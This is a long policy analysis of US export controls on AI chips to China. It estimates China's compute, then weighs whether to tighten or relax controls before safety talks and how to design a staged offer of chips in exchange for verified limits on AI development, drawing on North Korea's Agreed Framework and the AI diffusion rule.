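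Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. A larger system due in late 2026 would link 8,192, but distant chips would have to share connections that could become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge it. Software causes further losses. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, could not complete the run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

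A national total also does not show how scattered the chips are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggled chips may be especially hard to combine into large clusters because Nvidia would not service them.

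Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index of inference performance that partly solves some of these problems by accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

These corrections mostly make remote access more important to a cutoff than its share of the total suggests, at least for training. Rented clusters contain leading Nvidia chips with mature software. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader replied that the delay should not matter for training and that Chinese rules on exporting user data were probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delay, since chips in a training run mostly communicate with others in the same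 building. The Carnegie Endowment also finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

### Chinese chips with foreign parts

Chinese-made chips look like the part of the total that Washington cannot touch, but many of them depend on foreign parts and machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It divides them by the source of their memory:

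- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that a Chinese supplier could provide;
- 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier;
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

So about a third of the chips need foreign memory, including the 910Cs, which are faster than the newer chips by the 8-bit measure. At the conversion rates above, these chips supply roughly 370,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about two-fifths. Without the chips that need foreign memory, Huawei would make 990,000 chips, which fits Forkast's warning that Huawei may struggle to reach even 1 million without more foreign memory.

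Most of the foreign memory Huawei depends on was already in China when 2026 began, which limits Washington's leverage. Stopping all new smuggling of memory would have deprived Huawei of only 80,000 chips, or about 5% of its 2026 compute. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, after which Huawei will have to rely on smugglers and Chinese memory makers.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of Huawei's Ascend processors. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC, but Epoch AI expects the 950 to rely much more on SMIC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculates that a large expansion of Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Memory has therefore limited production more than SMIC's capacity has.

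Wafer counts overstate output because some chips on each wafer are faulty. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is about *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres. If *D* were 0.2 (an invented figure), 26% of 665-square-millimetre chips would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre chips. These are roughly the sizes of the processor pieces in Huawei's 910C and 950, and Epoch AI thinks that Huawei made the 950's pieces smaller for this reason.

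SMIC also relies on foreign chipmaking machines. The Institute for Progress blames American and allied controls on this equipment for China's inability to make AI chips in large numbers. The United States and its allies could still tighten these controls, but that would reduce only future production.

### How much Washington could add

American rules ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and reportedly limit each approved buyer to 75,000 H200s, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* If the ten Chinese firms that Washington had approved by May 2026 each bought the maximum, they would receive 750,000 chips. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these sales would increase ChinaTalk's total by about 26% and almost match Huawei's output for the year. A sale of three million H200s would exceed everything China could make for itself until 2028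 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It would also more than double China's current compute.

These figures measure the largest offers Washington could make under each set of rules, not what those offers are worth to Beijing, which had held up the approved H200 sales.

### What a cutoff could remove

Suppose that Washington decides to punish a violation and wants to know how much of China's present compute it could remove at once. Chips inside China keep running, so the immediate loss comes entirely from remote access. Let *R* be the compute that China rents abroad, *H* the compute inside China, and *c* the share of the rented compute that customers would lose and could not replace elsewhere. Then

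share removed = *cR* / (*H* + *R*).

ChinaTalk's central estimates for the other three channels put *H* at 1,816,000 H100-equivalents. The low, middle and high values of *R* come from ChinaTalk's range for remote access. Nobody has measured *c*, so the values used for it here are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute, *R* | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Share lost for good, *c* | 50% | 75% | 100% |
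| Compute removed, *cR* | 300,000 | 770,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total before the cutoff, *H* + *R* | 2,416,000 | 2,842,000 | 3,616,000 |
| Share removed | 12% | 27% | 50% |

The high case is an upper limit, since the November 2026 rule exempts data centres that provide Chinese firms with only a little compute. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's higher one would lower the middle case only from 27% to 25%. Smuggling matters more for the compute that China adds each year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone, more than half of what it expects Huawei to make in 2026.

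Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from *R* and *c*, and the US government is better placed than anyone else outside China to reduce it. ChinaTalk proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers, and licence applications under the new rule should reveal some of the same information. Until the US government has that information, its negotiators would be threatening a loss that the Chinese government can estimate better than they can.

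## Choosing whether to tighten or relax controls before talks

Before a government can offer chips or threaten to withhold them, it has to decide how strict its controls should be when talks begin. Stricter controls leave it more to offer but less to take away. But the American dispute of 2026 was mostly about whether falling further behind in AI because of the controls would make Beijing more or less willing to accept limits.

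The dispute began in early May, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments might discuss AI at their summit in Beijing. The news site Domino Theory found that some American experts thought safety talks required keeping or tightening controls, while others thought the talks required loosening them. On 19 May China confirmed that there would be a dialogue but gave little detail about what it would cover.

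### The case for tightening first

McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and says Beijing believes it can catch up. Limits on AI development would take away that chance. In return, China would get some protection against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, but he thinks Beijing values that less. He therefore expects China to refuse meaningful limits for now, or to accept them and cheat.

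He would change this by stopping licensed chip sales, smuggling, remote access and the use of American chipmaking technology. He estimates that this could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, though he publishes no calculation. If China were that far behind, it would have reason to fear American AI and might accept limits on its own systems in exchange for even modest limits on American ones. It would also be more likely to comply, because better American models would help Washington detect violations and retaliate.

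McGuire wants any dialogue to cover only safety, with export controls off the agenda. Under this plan, Washington would eventually trade restraint in its own AI development rather than chips, and the controls are meant to make Beijing want that restraint more.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, takes a similar view. It argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, and that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. If so, a long lead could make AI safer even without an agreement with China.

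Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. As evidence on safety, it cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is evidence that a Chinese developer was less careful, but not that a wider gap would make anyone more careful.

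Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for Washington, told CNBC during the Beijing summit that he doubted the two countries would be having "the same discussions" if China were as far ahead as the United States is, Domino Theory reports. His remark offers only limited support for tightening controls, because he was comparing an American lead with a Chinese one and didn't address whether an American lead of twenty-four months would help more than one of eight. He was also referring to discussions about keeping AI models away from non-state actors, which is much easier to agree on than limits on what either state may build.

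A longer lead would also take time to build. Let *L* be the lag, meaning how long ago the best American models were as capable as the best Chinese models are now. Let *v* be the speed at which Chinese developers cover that ground, as a fraction of the speed at which the Americans covered it. The lag then grows by 1 − *v* months every month, so

months needed = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (1 − *v*),

where *L*₀ is the present lag and *L*₁ the one Washington wants. If tighter controls halved China's speed (an invented figure), the lag would take 20 months to grow from eight months to eighteen, and 32 months to reach twenty-four. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, it would take 10 and 16 months. McGuire says that AI's capability as a hacking weapon is doubling every four months. At that rate it would grow 32-fold in 20 months, while the two governments still had no agreement.

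Talks could start sooner if the mere prospect of falling behind were enough to make Beijing react, and McGuire does want Beijing to see the gap as rapidly expanding. But Beijing would have to believe that the new controls will hold, even though smugglers and foreign data centres got round the old ones for years.

### The case for relaxing controls in exchange

Mallaby agrees with McGuire on more than their public debate suggests. In his interview with The Wire China, he says Washington could open talks with the controls still in place, and he would loosen them only as part of a deal. They disagree about whether the controls bring any benefit worth keeping.

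Mallaby estimates that the United States leads China in AI by six months, after more than three years of chip controls. He argues that a lead that short does nothing to keep open-weight Chinese models away from criminals and terrorists. An agreement with Beijing might, so he thinks Washington should be willing to give up some of its lead to get one. He doesn't think distrust rules out an agreement, since the United States made agreements with the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, who had put missiles in Cuba.

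His evidence that China would be interested is thin, as he admits. It consists of about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour, in which people brought up AI safety without being asked. His translator warned him that this was a conversation among the elite, and that the Communist Party was largely unwilling to do anything but accelerate.

McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as training runs grow, and has told Mallaby that the case for the controls will get stronger if American companies restrict access to their best models, which would make distillation harder. If McGuire is right, and China's own chip production does not grow too quickly in the meantime, the controls will give Washington more leverage in two years than they do now, and it should not trade them away early.

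### The case for keeping chips out of the talks

A third position is that talks on AI risk should not involve trading concessions. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings where technical experts from both governments would compare ways of testing models before release and of reducing the risk that AI helps someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Each side would adopt whatever it found useful, whether or not the other did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject a deal in which China would get more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open-source models.

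Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought the policy was sensible in itself, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

This approach needs very little trust, so it can start at once. But it can produce only restraint that each country would choose anyway. A limit that requires China to give something up, such as a cap on training, would have to come from a separate negotiation. McGuire also thinks the nuclear statement is a poor template, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

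McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want export controls off the agenda, but for different reasons. McGuire wants to tighten them without having to bargain over them. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep a dispute over controls from disrupting the talks, and they add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models either. MacCarthy goes further in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026), arguing for a relaxed export policy on its own merits because he thinks the controls only help Beijing's push for self-sufficiency.

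### Whether tighter controls would end the talks

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic never explains how cooperation on safety would survive what he calls "sharper competitive denial". Domino Theory quotes him warning that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder. Washington could address the part about tone by tightening controls with less rhetoric. His objection to the denial itself is harder to answer. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes that Chinese state media already accuse the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

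In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation with Beijing on verification. Inspectors may one day rely on features built into chips to check how owners use them, and Beijing would have to trust those features. Ding allows that the controls might still be worth it.

In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But it did not break off talks in November 2026, when Washington issued its rule on remote access three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but according to Bessent in The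 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Xi still agreed at the meeting that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

Tightening does not automatically end talks, and it may even have made Beijing more careful. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs good relations with Trump to stop further controls. China did promise to involve humans in military decisions, but that promise does not limit AI development, and China gave up little by making it. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought the chance of safety talks had probably shrunk. She blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and infighting in Washington that left Beijing unsure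 whom to talk to.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They met in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

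McGuire says the Americans outlined the most important shared risks while the Chinese complained about chip controls, and he concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations and recommend that both countries send senior officials together with experts. Both explanations could be true, since a government that wanted to discuss chip controls would have had good reason to send diplomats.

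The Geneva meeting also gives some support to Mallaby's proposed trade, which depends on Beijing wanting the controls lifted. Beijing brought up the controls even at a meeting about safety, so it must want them lifted. But neither McGuire nor MacCarthy and Schonander mention any Chinese offer in return, so it isn't clear whether Beijing was asking for a deal or just protesting.

The meeting also showed that Washington cannot keep the subjects apart on its own, because Chinese delegates can raise chips even when the US leaves them off its agenda. Separation worked better in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York with export controls kept out of the discussion. Trump and Xi agreed on it later that month. However, China would concede much less by joining an alert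 system than by accepting a limit on its AI.

### Whether a state that is behind accepts limits

McGuire also relies on China's attitude to nuclear arms control. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. According to a columnist for the conservative site Townhall, a Chinese counterpart in Beijing similarly remarked that nuclear coordination with the Americans had not ended well for the Soviet Union. McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments, but he gives no examples.

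This helps explain why China resists limits now, but it does not mean China would accept them if it fell further behind. If its strategists see arms control as a way for the strong to stay ahead, a wider gap should make them more suspicious.

China's nuclear history mostly supports the same conclusion. In 1963 it refused to join the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, calling it a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It tested its first bomb the next year. It signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, less than two months after its last declared test, though like the United States it has not ratified it. In 2020 it declined to join American and Russian talks on limiting warheads because its arsenal was far smaller. China was still well behind the United States in 1996, so being behind did not in itself prevent an agreement. Its willingness to accept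 limits seems to have depended on whether it already had the weapons it thought it needed.

The Soviet case is mixed. Moscow signed the 1963 treaty when it had far fewer warheads than Washington. McGuire attributes that agreement to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, and points out that Chinese leaders have had no such experience. The two countries first limited their missile numbers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

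How acceptable a limit is to each side therefore depends on its design. An agreement that fixed each country's compute in proportion to what it has today would make China's inferiority permanent. If the agreement instead set the same cap on training for both countries, at about the level of the best American models, China could keep advancing until it reached the cap, while American developers would have to stop. Beijing should find an equal cap much easier to accept than a proportional one, and Washington should find it much harder.

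### Whether a state that is ahead accepts limits

McGuire's plan works only if Washington is prepared to limit its own AI once it is far ahead. He says China would have little leverage in such a negotiation, so it is unclear why Washington would give China anything.

One possible answer is that a longer lead makes it safer to slow down. If American developers stopped at a cap and Chinese developers kept advancing at the pace the Americans had set, an eight-month lead would last eight months and a 24-month lead would last 24 months. Anthropic uses the same logic in its argument about races.

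But a government with a large enough lead to slow down may still not want to. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That reason would apply however large the lead was. Two months later he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though CNA notes that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Some Washington analysts oppose any binding limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks and voluntary norms but says negotiators must avoid binding commitments "at all costs".

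A narrow gap may give both governments a stronger motive to negotiate. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues that as the gap closes, neither side can afford to let the other turn frontier AI into a weapon without some understanding of the red lines. Ding also doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He cites a theoretical study of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. That result concerns the number of competitors, not the gap between them, so it doesn't settle whether a large lead makes AI safer.

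If both effects are real, tightening controls first could defeat its own purpose. A US lead large enough to make China want an agreement may also be large enough that the United States sees no need for one.

### Evidence that would separate the positions

The revival of talks in 2026 does not show which view is right, because too much had changed since Geneva. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called 2026 a much better time to talk than 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. McGuire could argue that this display of American power impressed Beijing, and Mallaby could argue that it revealed a shared danger. A supporter of looser controls could point out that Washington had opened the way to H200 sales in January.

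The November rule on remote access will be more informative if analysts keep measuring the gap between the best American and Chinese models. If the gap widens and Beijing begins to offer caps or inspections, McGuire will have been right about China. If it widens and Beijing instead cancels meetings, or demands an end to the controls before discussing anything else, Triolo will have been right. If the gap stays at six to eight months even though Washington enforces the rule, Mallaby's claim that the controls achieve little will look much stronger.

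Washington could test Mallaby's proposal more directly by asking Beijing in private which externally verified limit it would accept in return for the removal of a particular control. Asking would not require loosening any controls. A specific answer would show that there is something to negotiate, whereas another general complaint about the controls would suggest that the Geneva delegation was not looking for a deal. It would also help to know whether Washington could name a limit it would accept for American companies, since McGuire's plan eventually needs one and Beijing is likely to ask.

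## Building an offer of chips for verified limits

An offer of chips for verified limits has to specify what the sender will supply, how much and to whom. It also has to specify the limit, how inspectors will check it and what would end supply. Most of these choices depend on how much the target would keep if it *defected*, meaning it took part of the reward and then broke the limit.

### Chips, rented compute, memory or equipment

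| Offer | What a defector keeps | What the sender can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Models already trained on it | All further use |
| Finished chips | Every chip delivered so far | New deliveries and servicing |
| Memory | Chips built with it, and any stockpile | New deliveries |
| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that go on making chips | New machines, spare parts and servicing |

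A defector keeps the least if it rents its compute, because the operator can close the account. Under the American rule of November 2026, BIS could license data centres to serve Chinese companies on condition that they accepted a limit on their AI development.

The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain, however. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress never passed. If a court struck down the rule, the US government would lose much of its power to offer or withdraw rented compute.

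A country that breaks the agreement can keep the chips it already has, but they won't stay useful forever. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) put the useful life of chips at three to five years and regard the refusal of future licences as Washington's strongest tool for enforcing a deal.

Memory chips would be a suitable offer to a country that makes its own processors, as China does. Its factories need a steady supply of memory, so the supplier could withhold deliveries. But memory is easy to store, as Huawei's stockpile shows, so the supplier would have to match deliveries to the factories' output.

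Equipment is the hardest to take back. If a set of machines lets a factory make 100,000 accelerators a year (an invented figure), then after four years the target has 400,000 accelerators, and the machines are still running. A sender that fears defection should therefore begin with rented compute and leave equipment until last, if it offers equipment at all. The target will want the opposite order, because the sender might break its word. One compromise is to start with rented compute and allow purchases after a year or two of successful inspections.

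### Which chips, how many and for whom

Measured by peak speed, 400,000 of Nvidia's H200s equal 400,000 H100s, while 400,000 of its newer B200s equal about a million. An offer should therefore specify an amount of compute as well as a number of chips. The amount also needs to grow, because a fixed amount shrinks every year relative to what the leading developers have. Promising chips one generation behind the best would adjust the offer automatically and keep the sender ahead, but Beijing has already delayed purchases of older chips.

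Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered it a manageable risk to supply the Gulf states with tens of thousands of chips over two to three years. They warned that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. China already trains frontier models and has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count. Another 400,000 would add 14%, so the risk to Washington is that China would move faster.

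Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer to divide chips among several companies, because a government would then find it harder to pool them for one huge model. This works only if the seller counts purchases by ultimate owner. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that a company could set up several shell organisations and collect a small allowance through each.

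In a bargain with China, the government would make the promise but companies would receive most of the chips. If one developer broke the limit, the sender would have to decide whether to stop supplying all of them. Cutting them all off would give Beijing a strong reason to police its companies, but it would also punish those that had complied.

### The limit and how to check it

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could check another's claims about its AI. The location of chips is the easiest to check. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, all with existing technology. Showing that the chips are not carrying out a large training run is harder. A data centre's operator could log everything the chips did, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work on computers both countries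 trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

How few chips the offer must contain depends on the limit. At the speed MIRI's drafters assume, 100,000 H100s working together could reach the drafters' cap of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, or about 0.1% of the time between quarterly inspections. Real clusters are slower, but inspectors would still have to account for nearly every hour. Under a hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations, the same chips would need about 16 weeks, which is longer than a quarter, but 400,000 chips would need only four weeks. A larger offer therefore requires a higher cap or closer inspection.

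Inspectors would also need access to the accelerators China already has. Otherwise a company could use the new chips as promised and carry out the forbidden run on its old ones.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making verification easier by restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only slow links to the outside. It could still run models that answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. If a sender supplied chips only in this form, inspectors would mostly need to check the wiring, although someone would have to keep monitoring it after delivery.

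More advanced methods will not be ready soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 technical methods of monitoring and control and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. One is a meter built into the chip to count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. An offer made in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on human inspectors.

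### A worked exchange

Suppose that the sender offers 400,000 accelerators in four quarterly lots of 100,000 and releases each lot after a successful inspection. We can express the target's gain from breaking the limit as the number of accelerators it would accept instead. Let that gain start at 50,000 and rise by 25,000 with each lot, since more chips make a forbidden project easier. All these figures are invented.

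| Lots received | Accelerators the target keeps | Accelerators still to come | Gain from defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400,000 | 50,000 | Comply |
| 1 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 | Comply |
| 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | Comply |
| 3 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 | Defect |
| 4 | 400,000 | 0 | 150,000 | Defect |

The target has reason to keep its promise only while the benefits it has yet to receive exceed the gain from defecting. Chips already delivered give it no reason to comply, because it keeps them either way.

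The table compares defecting now with complying permanently. A patient target could also comply until the fourth lot arrived and then defect with all 400,000 accelerators. The last lot can therefore delay a violation but not prevent one. A sender that foresees this has reason to withhold the fourth lot. The third then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it.

Saving more of the reward for the end helps a little. If the four lots were 40,000, 60,000, 100,000 and 200,000 accelerators, the target would still have 200,000 to come after the third lot, compared with the 100,000 it could gain by defecting. But it would have to trust the sender to deliver half the reward in the final quarter, and after that it would again have no further chips to lose by defecting.

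A continuing flow works better, because there is always another lot to come. Let *v* be the number of accelerators in each quarterly lot. Let *q* be the value to the target of a lot due next quarter, as a fraction of the value of one today. All future lots together are then worth

*vq* + *vq*² + *vq*³ + … = *vq* / (1 − *q*).

If *v* is 100,000 and *q* is 0.9, the flow is worth 900,000 accelerators, and this value stays the same from quarter to quarter. The target's stock grows at first, but chips wear out. If they last four years, the stock levels off at 16 quarterly lots, or 1.6 million accelerators. The gain from defecting levels off at 450,000, so the target still does better by complying.

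This result depends on the sender's reliability. Suppose the target also sees a one-in-ten chance each quarter that the sender will end supply over an unrelated dispute. Then *q* falls to 0.81 and the flow is worth only about 426,000 accelerators, so the target eventually does better by defecting. Renting out the accelerators would avoid much of this problem, because the target would lose them when it defected and its gain would stay near 50,000.

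### When supply should stop

The agreement should list in advance what would delay or end supply, so that the target knows how to earn the next shipment and the sender cannot invent a reason to withhold it. A missing record might delay a shipment, while a forbidden training run would end deliveries. Automatic penalties could make the threat to end deliveries more believable.

A refusal to admit inspectors should count as a failed inspection, or a violator could avoid failing by keeping inspectors out. The November 2026 rule already works in a similar way. As WilmerHale explains, if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information to show compliance, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

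### Why rewards are difficult between rivals

The political scientist David Baldwin compared promises with threats in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). A threat burdens the sender when it fails and has to be carried out, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds and has to be kept. A promise of chips is unusual because keeping it would earn American companies money. The burden on Washington would be letting a rival have more compute. A government that offers 400,000 accelerators must therefore be willing to see China use them.

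Baldwin also argued that people judge a reward against what they already expect. After several deliveries, the target will count on the next one and regard its loss as a punishment, so continuing deliveries carry some of the force of a threat. For the same reason, Washington cannot get much in return for chips that Beijing already expects to be able to buy. BIS already considers H200 sales case by case without asking for limits on AI, so Beijing would judge a later offer to trade H200s for such limits against that policy.

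Drezner's *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999) explains why governments often avoid rewards. Bargains are hard to negotiate and enforce, especially outside shared institutions, since either side can take what it wants and then break its word. A government that expects future conflict also worries that the reward will strengthen its opponent. The United States and China have both problems. Inspections and staged deliveries reduce the risk of being cheated, but the exchange would strengthen China even if both sides kept their word.

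### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The United States and North Korea tried a staged exchange of this kind in the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea shut down its plutonium-producing reactor and the plant that separated the plutonium, stopped building two larger reactors and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would also get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

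The order of the steps protected the sender well. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production before it received the key nuclear parts for the new reactors. The consortium could stop the ongoing oil deliveries, and earlier deliveries were of no further use once North Korea had burned the oil.

But the sender delivered late. Oil shipments often fell behind schedule, partly because Congress was slow to provide money, and the consortium poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. North Korea caused some of the delay by landing commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996 and firing a missile over Japan in 1998. The reactors, which were the main reward, kept moving further into the future. In the worked exchange, with *q* at 0.9, a one-year delay would cut the value of every remaining lot by about a third.

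In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make material for a bomb. The consortium suspended its oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT and restarted its reactor. It also extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods, which had stayed in the country throughout the freeze. It tested a bomb in 2006.

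The late deliveries may have encouraged North Korea to look for another route to a bomb, or North Korea may have planned to cheat all along. The agreement stopped plutonium production at the monitored sites for eight years, but the inspectors could not see the enrichment work, and North Korea kept the means to reverse the freeze. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors watched only the chips supplied under it, or if a developer stopped a forbidden training run but kept a copy of the half-trained model.

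### The AI diffusion rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, is the closest the United States has come to a general system of offering chips in exchange for conditions. The Biden administration published the rule in its last days. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other adversaries remained shut out. Most other countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, or twice as many if they signed an agreement with the US government.

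Companies from those countries could buy far more if BIS approved them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives a limit of 320,000 advanced chips per company through 2027. BIS set that limit one generation behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

In return, these companies had to accept many conditions. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the guidelines as of August 2026, lists security standards and a credible plan or record of respecting human rights among them. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the application rules, applicants also had to explain how much compute each use required and how they would keep certain Chinese equipment out of their data centres. An older BIS requirement also made approved users accept on-site reviews by American officials.

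None of these conditions limited the models that a buyer could train. The closest to such a limit was a control on closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model had used at the time. The rule required a licence to export such a model's weights and also restricted training such models abroad. This affected where companies could develop the most powerful models without limiting how powerful they could be.

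The diffusion rule was never really tested, so it can show how officials might write such conditions but not whether buyers would obey them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, in a document that says the rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports.

The new rule on remote access, which repealed it, comes closer to a bargain over AI itself. It lets data centres serve Chinese companies without a licence if the compute is only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a website shows its users. The data centre's supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exception excludes any system that generates new content, according to WilmerHale. BIS has thus made access depend on what kind of AI the customer runs. An agreement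 could do the same for other permitted uses, although a report is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

### The Gulf chip deals

Buyers in the Gulf have made concessions for chips. During the Biden administration, the Emirati company G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei technology and partnered with Microsoft. In exchange, it could buy Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this single deal took months to negotiate.

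The Trump administration has allowed much larger sales. It approved up to 35,000 chips each for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), and 300,000 for Qatar in November 2026. Up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips will go to data centres owned by American companies. These chips will be in Qatar, but an American operator will control them, so the arrangement falls between a sale and a rental.

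In July 2026 Washington went further and let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department cited Emirati help against Iran, as well as trade and investment (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 will lose this access on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies. They would then have to apply to BIS.

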